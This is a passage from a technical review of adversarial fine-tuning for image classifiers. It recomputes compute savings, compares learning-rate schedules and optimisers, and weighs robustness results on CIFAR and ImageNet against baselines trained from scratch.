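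On CIFAR-100, one model trained from scratch does use the same WRN-28-10 architecture. Fine-tuning beats it by 2.8 points of robust accuracy and about six points of clean accuracy. Against the deeper WRN-32-10, which has 22.50% robust accuracy in the same table, the lead in robust accuracy is only 0.8 points, a difference that early stopping could easily make.

### Recounting the saving

Fine-tuning cuts training time on CIFAR-10 from 5,418 minutes to 486, a factor of 11.1. The factor is about 10.3 on CIFAR-100 and 8.8 on ImageNet, so "8–10×" is a reasonable summary of the tables. However, these figures exclude the clean training, which the CIFAR-10 table lists at 780 minutes. Including it brings the fine-tuning total to 1,266 minutes and reduces the factor to 4.3. On CIFAR-100, clean training adds 750 minutes and reduces the factor to about 4.

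The omission is fair for ImageNet, because the checkpoint was public. For CIFAR, Jeddi and colleagues trained the checkpoints themselves, for about as many epochs as the baseline's adversarial training run.

The times in minutes are also hard to compare because Jeddi and colleagues don't name their hardware. Each of their fine-tuning epochs took 48.6 minutes, compared with about 26 for a baseline epoch, even though their network was smaller. They must have used more attack steps, a slower machine or less efficient code. Counting forward and backward passes avoids most of this uncertainty. By that count, the baseline's 205 epochs of PGD-7 take 1,640 units of compute.

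| Attack steps assumed in fine-tuning | Fine-tuning only | Saving | With 200 clean epochs | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 80 units | 20.5-fold | 280 units | 5.9-fold |
| 10 | 110 units | 14.9-fold | 310 units | 5.3-fold |

By this measure, the saving over that baseline is larger than published. But the baseline was trained for much longer than necessary. In *You Only Propagate Once*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) trained a WRN-34-10 with PGD-10 for 105 epochs, which took 2,713 minutes on a GTX 1080 Ti. It reached 87.30% clean accuracy and 47.04% under PGD-20, both slightly better than the baseline.

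The table from which Jeddi and colleagues took their single-step result also includes an even shorter run. Wong and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 from scratch with PGD-7 and a cyclic learning rate, and reached 50.69% robust accuracy in 68.8 minutes. At their reported speed, that is about 40 epochs, or 320 units. Compared with this run, fine-tuning with seven attack steps would reduce compute by a factor of four if the standard checkpoint already exists, but by a factor of only about 1.1 if it has to be trained first.

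The robust accuracies are also close, at 50.69% and 51.7%. The 50.69% was measured with a harder test, which used 50 attack steps and ten random restarts instead of 20 steps. Fine-tuning has a clear advantage here in clean accuracy, 88.15% against 82.46%, though part of that may come from its larger network.

### Faster methods on CIFAR-10

The CIFAR-10 table of Jeddi and colleagues already includes three methods that trained a model from scratch in less time than fine-tuning took. The papers on these methods report further results that Jeddi and colleagues left out.

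| Training from scratch | Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Minutes | In their table |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-step with random start | ResNet-18 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12 | yes |
| PGD-7, cyclic learning rate | ResNet-18 | 82.46% | 50.69% | 69 | no |
| ATTA, 1 step | WRN-34-10 | 85.71% | 50.96% | 134 | yes |
| ATTA, 1 step, TRADES loss | WRN-34-10 | 85.04% | 54.50% | 199 | no |
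| ATTA, 3 steps | WRN-34-10 | 85.44% | 52.56% | 267 | no |
| YOPO | WRN-34-10 | 86.70% | 47.98% | 476 | yes |
| ATTA, 10 steps | WRN-34-10 | 83.80% | 54.33% | 690 | no |

YOPO, the method of Zhang and colleagues, reduces the attack's computation by running most of its steps through the first layer only. It runs a full pass through the network, then reuses the gradient that reaches the first layer for several small changes to the image.

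*Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2019) introduced ATTA, which stores the perturbation of each training image and continues from it in the next epoch. A perturbed image that fools the network in one epoch usually still fools it in the next, so one attack step per epoch can build a strong attack over several epochs. With three steps per epoch, ATTA reached higher robust accuracy than the ten-epoch recipe in 267 minutes, without starting from a checkpoint. With one step and the TRADES loss, which penalises differences between the network's outputs for an image and its attacked version, it reached 54.50% robust accuracy.

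These times were measured on an RTX 2080 Ti and the fine-tuning time on an unnamed machine, so the exact ratios mean little. Still, fine-tuning was neither the fastest way to reach about 51% nor the most robust option then available for a few hours of training. Its advantage was two to three points more clean accuracy than ATTA with one or three steps.

Differences of a point or so in the robustness column can't rank the methods, because test settings can change a score by more than that. In the ATTA paper, the one-step network's PGD-20 score fell from 50.96% to 49.56% with a different step size, and to 48.48% with 20 random restarts. Jeddi and colleagues' network scores 0.7 points higher than the one-step network, but they give neither the step size nor the number of restarts for their test.

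They also didn't run AutoAttack, which had appeared earlier that year. They argued that a network robust against PGD is robust against every attack that uses gradients. Croce and Hein's results, which include PGD-trained networks, contradict this.

### The claim to be first

Jeddi and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had made an already trained network robust without adversarial training from scratch, but earlier work had done so on a smaller scale.

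*DeepFool* (2015), which introduced the attack of that name, describes a basic version of adversarial fine-tuning. The researchers took trained networks for CIFAR-10 and for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, halved the learning rate and trained for five more epochs on perturbed images alone. They used the same perturbed images throughout, whereas later methods recompute them as the weights change. Fine-tuning on DeepFool examples could improve ordinary test accuracy, but fine-tuning on FGSM examples lowered it in every experiment.

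The 2018 experiment by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, which used 20 epochs of fine-tuning, is even closer. In early 2020, Gupta and colleagues also started with clean images and switched to adversarial ones to save time, but they did so within a single training run.

The idea was therefore not new, but Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues did not propose fine-tuning as a cheaper substitute for adversarial training from scratch. Jeddi and colleagues did. They gave a specific schedule and applied it on ImageNet, where one of their checkpoints had been trained on far more data than anyone would normally use for adversarial training.

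### Later tests by other groups

Two other groups fine-tuned standard checkpoints on CIFAR-10, but each used 20 epochs and its own schedule, so neither exactly replicated the ten-epoch recipe.

*Adversarially Robust Learning via Entropic Regularization* explicitly follows Jeddi and colleagues, using ATENT, a form of adversarial training that adds random noise to the attack steps. Fine-tuning a clean-trained WRN-34-10 at a learning rate of 0.0001 gave 52.1% robust accuracy at 8/255, close to Jeddi and colleagues' 51.7%. But ATENT from scratch, with the best stopping point out of 76 epochs, gave 57.23% under PGD-20. This comparison is fairer than the original because it uses the same network and training method for both and stops the baseline early. Fine-tuning takes about a quarter of the compute, not counting the compute used to train the checkpoint, but loses five points of robust accuracy.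 The low learning rate may account for some of that loss.

Fine-tuning did better in the second test. *Adversarial Finetuning with Latent Representation Constraint to Mitigate Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2023) reports 100 epochs of clean training followed by 20 epochs with PGD-10. The learning rate started at its highest value, 0.025, and halved every two epochs in the second half of the run, so the schedule had a fast decay but no slow start. Under AutoAttack, plain fine-tuning beat PGD training from scratch by 4.7 points with a WRN-34-10 and by 1.2 points with a ResNet-18.

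The same experiments also address the worry about forgetting clean images. The researchers compared the network's internal features for clean test images before and after fine-tuning. The cosine similarity was 0.753, so most of what the checkpoint had learned survived without a slow start. The similarity between the checkpoint and a network trained from scratch was only 0.255, but a different order of neurons alone can lower this number. Despite the preserved features, fine-tuning gave about the same clean accuracy as training from scratch, 87.54% against 87.14% with the WRN-34-10 and 84.08% against 84.71% with the ResNet-18. The large gains in clean accuracy that Jeddi and colleagues reported on CIFAR-100 may therefore depend on the dataset or on their gentler schedule.

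## When to switch to adversarial examples, and at what learning rate

Jeddi and colleagues finished clean training before they introduced adversarial examples. Gupta and colleagues also began with clean images, but concluded that the switch has to come before clean training has converged. If that were true in general, fully trained public checkpoints would be useless for adversarial fine-tuning. But the late switches probably did badly because Gupta and colleagues kept a single learning-rate schedule running through the switch.

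### Adversarial examples from early epochs

The weights change quickly early in training, so an adversarial example made at epoch 5 targets a very different network from the one at epoch 150. Gupta and colleagues tested how much these old examples still affect the final network. They trained a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 from scratch with PGD-10 at 8/255, used the weights from earlier epochs to attack the test images, and ran the final network on the resulting images.

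The final network classified adversarial examples from early epochs almost as well as clean images. It was less accurate on those from later epochs. The sharpest drop came at the first cut in the learning rate, after which the weights changed little. A ResNet-50 showed the same pattern. Gupta and colleagues took this to mean that early adversarial examples add little robustness and aren't worth computing.

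The test is weaker evidence than it looks, since the final network may resist old examples because it trained on similar ones. Attacks also become much weaker when transferred between dissimilar networks. In another of their experiments, a robust network correctly classified 86.7% of adversarial images computed against an ordinary network, compared with 87.9% of clean images. Training without early adversarial examples would test more directly whether they matter.

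### Delayed adversarial training

Gupta and colleagues call their method delayed adversarial training. It adds one setting, the switching epoch S. The network trains on clean images up to epoch S, and from then on PGD perturbs every batch before the weight update. Setting S = 0 gives adversarial training from scratch. Earlier "curriculum" methods also made the early epochs easier, but they used weaker attacks, which still take compute.

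S can be fixed in advance or chosen during training. The automatic version records the average clean training loss L in each epoch i and switches as soon as

$$|L_i-\bar L_i|\le \frac{D}{100}\,\bar L_i,\qquad \bar L_i=\frac{1}{W}\sum_{j=1}^{W}L_{i-j}$$

The switch happens once the loss is within D per cent of its average over the previous W epochs. With W = 5 and D = 5, for example, a loss of 0.200 after five epochs averaging 0.208 would trigger it, but a loss of 0.150 would not. Gupta and colleagues chose this signal because the clean loss flattened at about the epoch from which adversarial examples made earlier in training began to fool the final network. They tuned W and D by experiment, and their training times, which are for single runs, don't include the tuning.

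With a high, constant learning rate, the loss stops falling before the network has converged, because the updates are too coarse to reduce it further. It drops again once the rate is cut. The rule is meant to switch to adversarial examples on this first plateau, when the weights can still change a lot.

### Early and late switches

Gupta and colleagues compared switching to adversarial examples after epochs 55, 65, 75, 85, 102 and 120 of a 155-epoch run on CIFAR-10. They used stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with a learning rate that started at 0.1 and fell tenfold after epochs 100, 105 and 150.

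After each switch, robust accuracy rose much faster than it had at the start of adversarial training from scratch. The four runs that switched before the first learning-rate cut ended with better accuracy than the from-scratch run. The two that switched later, at epochs 102 and 120, lost both clean and robust accuracy.

The main results for CIFAR-10 compare adversarial training from scratch with delayed adversarial training. Robust accuracy is under PGD-10 at 8/255.

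| Network and length of run | From scratch: hours | Robust | Clean | Delayed: hours | Robust | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10, 155 epochs | 14.7 | 48.5% | 86.8% | 7.8 | 49.7% | 87.9% |
| WRN-28-10, early stopping | 10.9 | 49.2% | 87.1% | 4.1 | 53.6% | 87.9% |
| ResNet-50, 155 epochs | 6.8 | 41.0% | 75.2% | 3.7 | 41.1% | 74.4% |
| ResNet-50, early stopping | 5.0 | 42.3% | 73.2% | 1.8 | 41.6% | 72.2% |
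| ResNet-18, 155 epochs | 2.5 | 37.0% | 73.8% | 1.6 | 40.4% | 72.8% |
| ResNet-18, early stopping | 1.9 | 40.6% | 71.0% | 0.9 | 41.1% | 69.9% |

Gupta and colleagues report a saving of up to 2.5×. With early stopping, the two larger networks slightly exceed this, at 2.7× and 2.8×. Without early stopping, the saving is at most 1.9×.

We can also roughly estimate the switch point from the training hours. A clean epoch of the WRN-28-10 took about 0.014 hours and an adversarial one about 0.095, so 7.8 hours corresponds to about 85 clean epochs followed by 70 adversarial ones. The same calculation gives only about 30 adversarial epochs for the early-stopped run. That is close to the length of a fine-tuning run, although the clean training before it was unfinished.

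The need to switch before the first learning-rate cut also limits the saving, because at least 55 of the 155 epochs in a full run must be adversarial. With PGD-10, the run then takes at least 705 units of compute instead of 1,705, a reduction by a factor of at most 2.4.

The improvement in robust accuracy is less certain than the saving in compute. Gupta and colleagues attribute the improvement to the from-scratch network overfitting to early adversarial examples that are irrelevant later. Robust overfitting is a simpler explanation, since the delayed run has fewer adversarial epochs in which to overfit. The ResNet-18 results fit this explanation, because the delayed run's lead shrinks from 3.4 points to 0.5 when both runs stop early. But on WRN-28-10 the lead grows from 1.2 points to 4.4, which robust overfitting alone doesn't explain.

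The ResNet baselines are also weak. *Adversarial Finetuning with Latent Representation Constraint to Mitigate Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff* reports 84.71% clean accuracy for a ResNet-18 trained from scratch with the same attack, eleven points more than here. The WRN-28-10 results are therefore more useful, and they held up under PGD-100, where the early-stopped delayed run reached 51.2% accuracy and the from-scratch run 47.4%.

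The saving also depends on the dataset. On CIFAR-100, delayed training cut the hours by 42% for a ResNet-50 and 46% for a ResNet-18, with no change in robust accuracy. On MNIST it cut them by only 14%.

To check that the results didn't depend on one long schedule, Gupta and colleagues also shortened the WRN-28-10 runs, with earlier learning-rate cuts and an earlier switch. Training from scratch then took 9.5 hours. Delayed training took 6.8 hours, a saving of 28%, and was almost two points more robust. Judging by the epoch times above, these runs lasted about 100 epochs, and about a third of the delayed run's epochs were clean. The saving is smaller because fewer epochs could be clean. The shortened delayed run also took longer than the early-stopped one, which took 4.1 hours, so stopping at the right time saved more than compressing the schedule.

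### Why the late switches probably failed

Gupta and colleagues blame learning-rate cuts for the poor results of late switching. They argue that a cut makes the network converge and that a converged network can't adapt to adversarial examples. They conclude that training on clean examples to full convergence and then switching "is not feasible".

The ten-epoch recipe seems to contradict this, as does the 20-epoch fine-tuning in ARREST, a method from *Adversarial Finetuning with Latent Representation Constraint*. ARREST's clean training included two tenfold cuts to the learning rate, so its checkpoint had also converged, yet plain fine-tuning from that checkpoint beat training from scratch.

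The difference probably comes from how the learning rate changed at the switch. When Gupta and colleagues switched late, the rate had already fallen, and they never raised it again. ARREST ended the clean phase at a rate of 0.001 and raised it to 0.025 to start fine-tuning.

Both groups used SGD with the same momentum and batch size on wide residual networks for CIFAR-10, so their learning rates are roughly comparable. The sum of the learning rates over the adversarial epochs is a crude measure of how far the weights could move after the switch.

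| Run | Rate before the switch | Rate after the switch | Adversarial epochs | Sum of their rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch after epoch 85 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 70 | 1.6 |
| Switch after epoch 102 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 53 | 0.08 |
| Switch after epoch 120 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 35 | 0.03 |
| ARREST fine-tuning | 0.001 | 0.025 | 20 | 0.33 |

The late switches had more adversarial epochs than ARREST, so a lack of epochs doesn't explain why they failed. But their learning rates, summed over those epochs, come to only a quarter and a tenth of ARREST's total. The network that switched after epoch 120 trained at such a low rate that it probably stayed close to the solution it had reached on clean examples.

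This explanation is an inference from separate experiments. The direct test would be to restart the learning rate at 0.025 from the epoch 120 weights and see whether the loss of accuracy disappears. Gupta and colleagues report no such run on CIFAR-10, although they did reset the optimiser and its learning rate at the switch in their MNIST experiments. Fully converged weights could therefore still be a slightly worse starting point, but the claim that they can't serve as one at all is hard to reconcile with the fine-tuning results.

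Even for someone who has to train the standard checkpoint first, training it to convergence before switching doesn't take more compute. ARREST's 100 clean epochs and 20 adversarial epochs take 320 units of compute. The early-stopped delayed run takes about 415 and leaves no finished standard checkpoint to reuse.

### Schedules that have worked

Fine-tuning schedules vary a lot, partly because they start from different kinds of weights. *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models* (Croce and Hein, 2022) fine-tunes robust checkpoints so that networks resistant to one kind of perturbation also resist others. *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (Mo, Wu and colleagues, 2022) uses a much longer schedule, training standard ImageNet checkpoints adversarially for 40 epochs. Vision transformers split an image into patches and learn how the patches relate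 to one another.

Another common schedule raises the learning rate gradually from near zero (warm-up), then lowers it along a cosine curve. *Full Fine-Tuning is not the Problem* (2026) tests this schedule on CLIP, a model that matches images with text, but without adversarial examples, so its row in the table is only for comparison.

| Schedule | Starting weights | Optimiser | Starting rate | How the rate changes | Epochs |
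|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, high, low (Jeddi and colleagues) | Standard | Adam | 0.0001 | Rises to 0.0005 over five epochs, then halves every epoch | 10 |
| Restart and halving (ARREST) | Standard | SGD | 0.025 | Constant for ten epochs, 0.02 from epoch 11, then halves every two epochs | 20 |
| Long plateau (Mo and colleagues) | Standard | SGD | 0.1 | Falls tenfold at epochs 36 and 38 | 40 |
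| Tenfold cuts (Croce and Hein) | Robust | SGD | 0.01 or 0.05 | Falls tenfold every epoch | 3 |
| Warm-up and cosine decay | CLIP, fine-tuned on clean images | Adam | Near zero, with a peak of 0.0001 | Rises over the first 5% of updates, then falls along a cosine curve | 30 |

All of these schedules end far below their peak learning rate, but they start differently. Only the low-high-low recipe and the clean CLIP runs start at a low rate, and both use Adam. The SGD schedules for adversarial fine-tuning start at their highest rate, so a low starting rate is not essential, at least with SGD.

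The three-epoch schedule is short because it starts from networks that are already robust. Its learning rates add up to at most 0.056, less than the total in the failed switch after epoch 102. When Croce and Hein applied it to a standard checkpoint, the network ended with much lower clean accuracy and less robustness to the three kinds of perturbation combined than networks that started from robust checkpoints. Even 15 epochs didn't close the gap in robustness. Resisting three kinds of perturbation is harder than resisting one, but the result is still a reason not to use a schedule designed for robust checkpoints on a standard one.

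The best learning rate also depends on the network. Croce and Hein tried 0.01 and 0.05 on CIFAR-10 and kept whichever worked better, usually 0.05 for smaller networks. On ImageNet they fine-tuned for one epoch, starting at 0.01 for most networks but at 0.0005 for one transformer. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) uses 0.001 with SGD to adapt robust networks to new attacks.

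These are all schedules for the learning rate. The perturbation size usually stays fixed throughout fine-tuning, according to *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (2025), though it can also be raised gradually.

### Rates that are too low or too high

If the learning rate is too low, the network can't move far enough from the weights it learned from clean examples in the available epochs. Clean accuracy may then stay high while robust accuracy stays below what the network could reach. More epochs can compensate, but they use up the compute that fine-tuning was meant to save.

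If the learning rate is too high, the first updates can destroy the features that made the checkpoint worth using. The danger is greatest at the switch, when the network still misclassifies nearly all attacked images. Gupta and colleagues saw the training loss rise almost vertically at that moment, and a high loss generally comes with large gradients.

Mo and colleagues observed the same problem in transformers, whose gradients exploded at the start of adversarial training. They fixed it with gradient clipping, which shrinks any gradient longer than a set limit, here a length of 1. Without clipping, two of their three networks, ViT-B and DeiT-S, ended at 10% accuracy, no better than guessing among ten classes. With clipping, those two reached 48.33% and 47.26% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. The third, Swin-B, trained successfully either way and gained only 0.4 points from clipping. Clipping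 made almost no difference to convolutional networks such as ResNets, which may be why the SGD schedules for them work without a slow start.

Adam needs more care at the start because of how it sizes its steps. It divides a running average of each weight's gradient g by the square root of a running average of g². At the first update, both averages contain only one gradient, so the change in each weight is

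$$\Delta\theta=-\eta\,\frac{g}{\sqrt{g^2}}=-\eta\,\mathrm{sign}(g)$$

Adam's first step moves every weight by the full learning rate η, however small its gradient is. For a network with n weights, the step has length η√n, which is 0.5 for 25 million weights and a learning rate of 0.0001. With a learning rate of 0.1 and the gradient clipped to length 1, SGD takes a step of length at most 0.1. Adam's first step is at least five times longer in this example, even though its learning rate is a thousand times smaller.

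### Comparisons of optimisers and warm-up

Most published schedules differ in network, dataset and length, so their results can't show which schedule is best. Jeddi and colleagues kept the checkpoint fixed in their plateau experiment, but they changed the total amount of training along with the schedule.

Mo and colleagues ran a better-controlled comparison. They trained two transformers from standard ImageNet checkpoints for 40 epochs with PGD-10 at 8/255, using each combination of two optimisers and two schedules. AdamW is a version of Adam that handles weight decay, a penalty on large weights, separately from the gradient. The cyclic schedule raises the learning rate and then lowers it, while the piecewise schedule is the long plateau in the table above. Imagenette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Accuracy under AutoAttack was as follows.

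| Optimiser and schedule | ViT-B, CIFAR-10 | Swin-B, CIFAR-10 | ViT-B, Imagenette | Swin-B, Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW, cyclic | 46.16% | 45.20% | 66.80% | 72.40% |
| AdamW, piecewise | 46.76% | 10.00% | 59.40% | 10.00% |
| SGD, cyclic | 48.91% | 45.46% | 66.60% | 74.40% |
| SGD, piecewise | 49.06% | 46.89% | 67.00% | 74.60% |

With SGD, the choice of schedule changed robust accuracy by less than 1.5 points. With AdamW, however, Swin-B fell to chance level on both datasets under the piecewise schedule. That schedule starts at the full learning rate, so the failure is consistent with the idea that Adam-type optimisers need to start at a low learning rate.

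SGD was the safer choice here, and its piecewise runs had the best result in every column. In ordinary fine-tuning, SGD often does worse. *How to Fine-Tune Vision Models with SGD* (2022) reports average accuracy of 91.5% with AdamW and 90.3% with SGD across seven models and five datasets, and a larger lead for AdamW on images unlike the training data. Advice about optimisers from ordinary fine-tuning may therefore not apply to adversarial fine-tuning.

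However, Mo and colleagues tested only one starting rate for each optimiser, 0.0005 for AdamW and 0.1 for SGD. The clean CLIP experiments suggest that a lower rate might have improved AdamW's results. Those experiments used six datasets with 1, 4 or 16 training images per class and three random seeds.

| Optimiser and schedule | Accuracy after 30 epochs |
|---|---|
| SGD | 74.61% |
| Adam, constant 0.0001 | 15.04% |
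| Adam, constant 0.000001 | 76.10% |
| Adam, 0.0001 with warm-up, then constant | 74.36% to 74.70% |
| Adam, 0.0001 with 5% warm-up, then cosine decay | 76.28% |
| Adam, 0.0001 with 20% warm-up, then cosine decay | 76.26% |

At a constant rate of 0.0001, Adam looks far worse than SGD. Dividing that rate by a hundred, or keeping it and adding a warm-up with cosine decay, makes Adam slightly better than SGD. Warm-up alone recovers nearly all of the lost accuracy, and the later decay adds less than two points. Extending the warm-up from 5% to 20% of the updates makes little difference.

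These results support the "slow start" part of "slow start, fast decay", at least for Adam, but they don't show that adversarial fine-tuning needs the same settings. Jeddi and colleagues started Adam at a learning rate of 0.0001 without losing what the checkpoint had learned, although a convolutional network with a full training set may tolerate larger steps than CLIP does with a few images per class.

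*Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification* (2024) also finds that the optimiser and the learning rate have to be judged together. In its ordinary fine-tuning runs, AdamW at 0.001 made networks forget what they had learned, and the CLIP models couldn't fit the new data. Lowering the rate to 0.00001 made the damage much milder. With SGD, a lower rate only delayed the forgetting.

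The learning rate therefore has to be tuned for each optimiser and network, and the compute used for tuning counts towards the total for fine-tuning. Trying three rates for ten epochs each with PGD-10 takes 330 units of compute, as much as 30 epochs of adversarial training from scratch. If the from-scratch run can use a known schedule and fine-tuning can't, the search alone may cancel the saving, even when a standard checkpoint is already available.

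## CIFAR: robustness by epoch, and comparison with training from scratch

Each extra epoch of adversarial fine-tuning adds some robustness but reduces the compute saved. On CIFAR-10, a standard checkpoint gains most of its robustness in the first few epochs and is still gaining after 15. After 20 epochs, a wide residual network is about five points less robust than one trained from scratch with early stopping, although its clean accuracy can be higher. Published comparisons often don't show this gap because their from-scratch baselines were trained for too long.

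### Three to fifteen epochs against three kinds of attack

Croce and Hein (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 3, 5, 7, 10 and 15 epochs. They started from either a standard checkpoint or one that already resisted ℓ∞ attacks.

The network had to resist three threat models at once. Colour values run from 0 to 1. The ℓ∞ attacker may change every value by up to 8/255. The ℓ2 attacker may add any perturbation of Euclidean length up to 0.5. The ℓ1 attacker may make changes whose absolute sizes add up to at most 12, which allows a few large changes. An image counts as robust "in the union" only if all three attackers fail on it.

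The training method, E-AT, attacks each batch with either an ℓ1 or an ℓ∞ perturbation. It chooses ℓ∞ with probability

$$p_\infty=\frac{e_\infty}{e_1+e_\infty}$$

where e₁ and e∞ are running averages of the network's training error under the two attacks. The attack that currently succeeds more often therefore gets more of the batches. An epoch takes about as long as one of ordinary adversarial training, 160 seconds against 151.

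E-AT doesn't train on ℓ2 attacks because a linear classifier that withstands the permitted ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks would already withstand the ℓ2 ones. A linear classifier that withstands two perturbations also withstands any weighted average of them, and the averages of the permitted ℓ1 and ℓ∞ perturbations include every perturbation with ℓ2 length up to about 0.6, more than the required 0.5. Deep networks aren't linear, but in the experiments E-AT gave about as much ℓ2 robustness as methods that train on ℓ2 attacks directly.

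The results by number of epochs were as follows.

| Epochs | Robust start: clean | ℓ∞ | Union | Standard start: clean | ℓ∞ | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83.7% | 48.1% | 7.7% | 94.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 3 | 82.3% | 43.4% | 41.2% | 66.6% | 29.9% | 29.8% |
| 5 | 83.0% | 45.2% | 43.1% | 70.6% | 33.8% | 33.4% |
| 7 | 83.1% | 44.6% | 42.6% | 72.1% | 36.1% | 35.6% |
| 10 | 84.0% | 44.9% | 42.8% | 75.4% | 37.1% | 36.9% |
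| 15 | 84.6% | 44.9% | 43.2% | 76.0% | 40.2% | 40.0% |

Each row is a separate run with its own learning-rate decay, so the rows aren't snapshots of a single long run.

From the robust checkpoint, union robustness reaches its final level within about five epochs. Later differences are no larger than chance would produce, since five repeats of the three-epoch run had a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Even one epoch can be nearly enough, as with a robust ResNet-50 whose union robustness rose from 5.0% to 42.8% after one epoch and to 43.4% after three.

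Robustness is still rising when fine-tuning from the standard checkpoint ends. The gap in union robustness between the two initializations shrinks from 11.4 points after three epochs to 3.2 after 15, and might close with more epochs. The gap in clean accuracy seems less likely to close, since it is 8.6 points after both 10 and 15 epochs. By then the standard checkpoint has lost more than 18 points of its original clean accuracy.

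Croce and Hein trained the same kind of network from scratch for 80 epochs. It reached 48.1% against ℓ∞ attacks when trained on those alone, and 43.0% when trained with E-AT to resist several attacks. Fine-tuning a standard checkpoint with E-AT for 15 epochs gave 40.2%. So of the 7.9 points between 48.1% and 40.2%, about five come from having to resist several attacks, and fewer than three from replacing the full run with short fine-tuning.

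E-AT from scratch reached 81.9% clean accuracy, almost six points more than the fine-tuned network, so the target doesn't explain the fine-tuned network's low clean accuracy. Fine-tuning for 15 epochs instead of training for 80 reduces compute about fivefold, not counting the compute used to train the standard checkpoint, but the resulting network is less accurate on clean images and less robust.

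### Stopping the from-scratch run at its peak

In the 200-epoch runs of Rice and colleagues, robust overfitting began soon after the first learning-rate drop at epoch 100, so nearly half of each run made the network less robust. The decline is large enough to reverse some comparisons with fine-tuning. On CIFAR-100, a ResNet-18's accuracy under PGD-10 fell 6.7 points, from a peak of 28.1% to 21.4% at the end of training. On the same dataset, the ten-epoch fine-tuning recipe of Jeddi and colleagues beat training the same architecture from scratch by only 2.8 points. Their fine-tuned network reached 23.29% under PGD-20, well below the peak of the smaller ResNet-18, although the fine-tuned network's clean accuracy was about 15 points higher.

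Cutting the learning rate sooner can also make robustness peak earlier. A ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 peaked at 53.3% accuracy under PGD-10 when the first cut came after epoch 100. Moving that cut to epoch 60 saved about 40 epochs but lowered the peak to 52.6%.

Choosing the best epoch by its test accuracy gives the baseline only a small unfair advantage. Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 training images, stopped when robust accuracy on those images was highest, and got 53.1% on the test set. The best checkpoint chosen on the test set had 53.3%.

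In the table, this gives 220 units of compute for 20 epochs of fine-tuning with PGD-10, or 320 including 100 epochs of clean training. The last row uses a run by Croce and Hein, who trained a WRN-28-10 from scratch with a learning rate that rises and falls once.

| From-scratch run with a ten-step attack | Units | Saving with a free checkpoint | Saving with 100 clean epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 epochs | 2,200 | 10-fold | 6.9-fold |
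| Stop just after a cut at epoch 100 | about 1,100 | 5-fold | 3.4-fold |
| Stop just after a cut at epoch 60 | about 660 | 3-fold | 2.1-fold |
| 30 epochs | 330 | 1.5-fold | 1.03-fold |

The saving from fine-tuning falls from tenfold to threefold when the baseline is a shorter run from scratch instead of the full 200-epoch run, and the shorter run is also more robust. If the compute used to train the standard checkpoint is counted, fine-tuning saves nothing over a 30-epoch run from scratch. All of these ratios assume that fine-tuning and training from scratch produce equally robust models.

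Single-step training further reduces the compute the baseline needs. Rice and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with FGSM for 50 epochs, which takes 100 units, using a learning rate that rose and then fell. The network reached 46.8% under PGD, matching the best checkpoint of a 200-epoch FGSM run. The number of epochs had to be chosen carefully, because a shorter run undertrained the network and a longer one brought back robust overfitting.

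### Twenty epochs under AutoAttack

In *Adversarial Finetuning with Latent Representation Constraint to Mitigate Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff*, Suzuki, Yamaguchi and colleagues introduce a method called ARREST and report results more favourable to fine-tuning. They fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 for 20 epochs, with and without two constraints that keep the network close to its checkpoint.

| Training | ResNet-18: clean | AutoAttack | WRN-34-10: clean | AutoAttack |
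|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 94.53% | 0% | 95.37% | 0% |
| PGD from scratch | 84.71% | 44.19% | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 84.08% | 45.36% | 87.54% | 48.74% |
| With distillation | 85.11% | 46.01% | 88.52% | 50.20% |
| With noisy replay | 85.52% | 45.29% | 88.94% | 48.63% |
| With both (ARREST) | 86.63% | 46.14% | 90.24% | 50.20% |

These results show that a standard checkpoint can keep more clean accuracy than it did with E-AT. After 20 epochs of fine-tuning against ℓ∞ attacks alone, the ResNet-18 has 84.08% clean accuracy, eight points more than after 15 epochs of E-AT. Its accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks is also about five points higher. Defending against only one type of attack is easier, which probably explains much of the difference, though the schedules differ too.

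On the WRN-34-10, plain fine-tuning takes less compute than training from scratch and gives a better result, but only against a weak baseline. Suzuki and colleagues didn't train that baseline themselves. According to their appendix, the 44.04% comes from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack.

The baseline's scores against FGSM, PGD-7 and PGD-20 exactly match those that Mądry and colleagues published in 2017, so it is almost certainly their network, which was trained with PGD-7 for 205 epochs without early stopping. The paper therefore compares a short run using ten attack steps with a long run using seven that had probably passed its peak robustness.

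The WRN-34-10 baseline's robustness is also suspiciously low for its size, slightly below that of the much smaller ResNet-18. Larger networks are usually more robust, and Rice and colleagues found that this holds even when robust overfitting occurs. The ResNet-18 comparison is probably more informative. Fine-tuning leads by only 1.2 points there, although the paper doesn't specify whether that baseline used early stopping.

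### What a stronger baseline changes

Croce and Hein report results for similar networks trained from scratch. They tested these networks with the two versions of PGD in AutoAttack, which they had found sufficient for adversarially trained networks, so the scores should be nearly comparable with those from full AutoAttack.

Their ResNet-18 reached 84.0% clean and 48.1% robust accuracy at the best checkpoint of an 80-epoch run. Plain fine-tuning by Suzuki and colleagues gave the same clean accuracy, but robust accuracy was 2.7 points lower. Fine-tuning took 320 units of compute, including the clean phase, against 880 for training from scratch. This is a 2.75-fold saving, or fourfold if a clean checkpoint is already available. The two ResNet-18s differ slightly in design, which could account for part of the gap in robustness.

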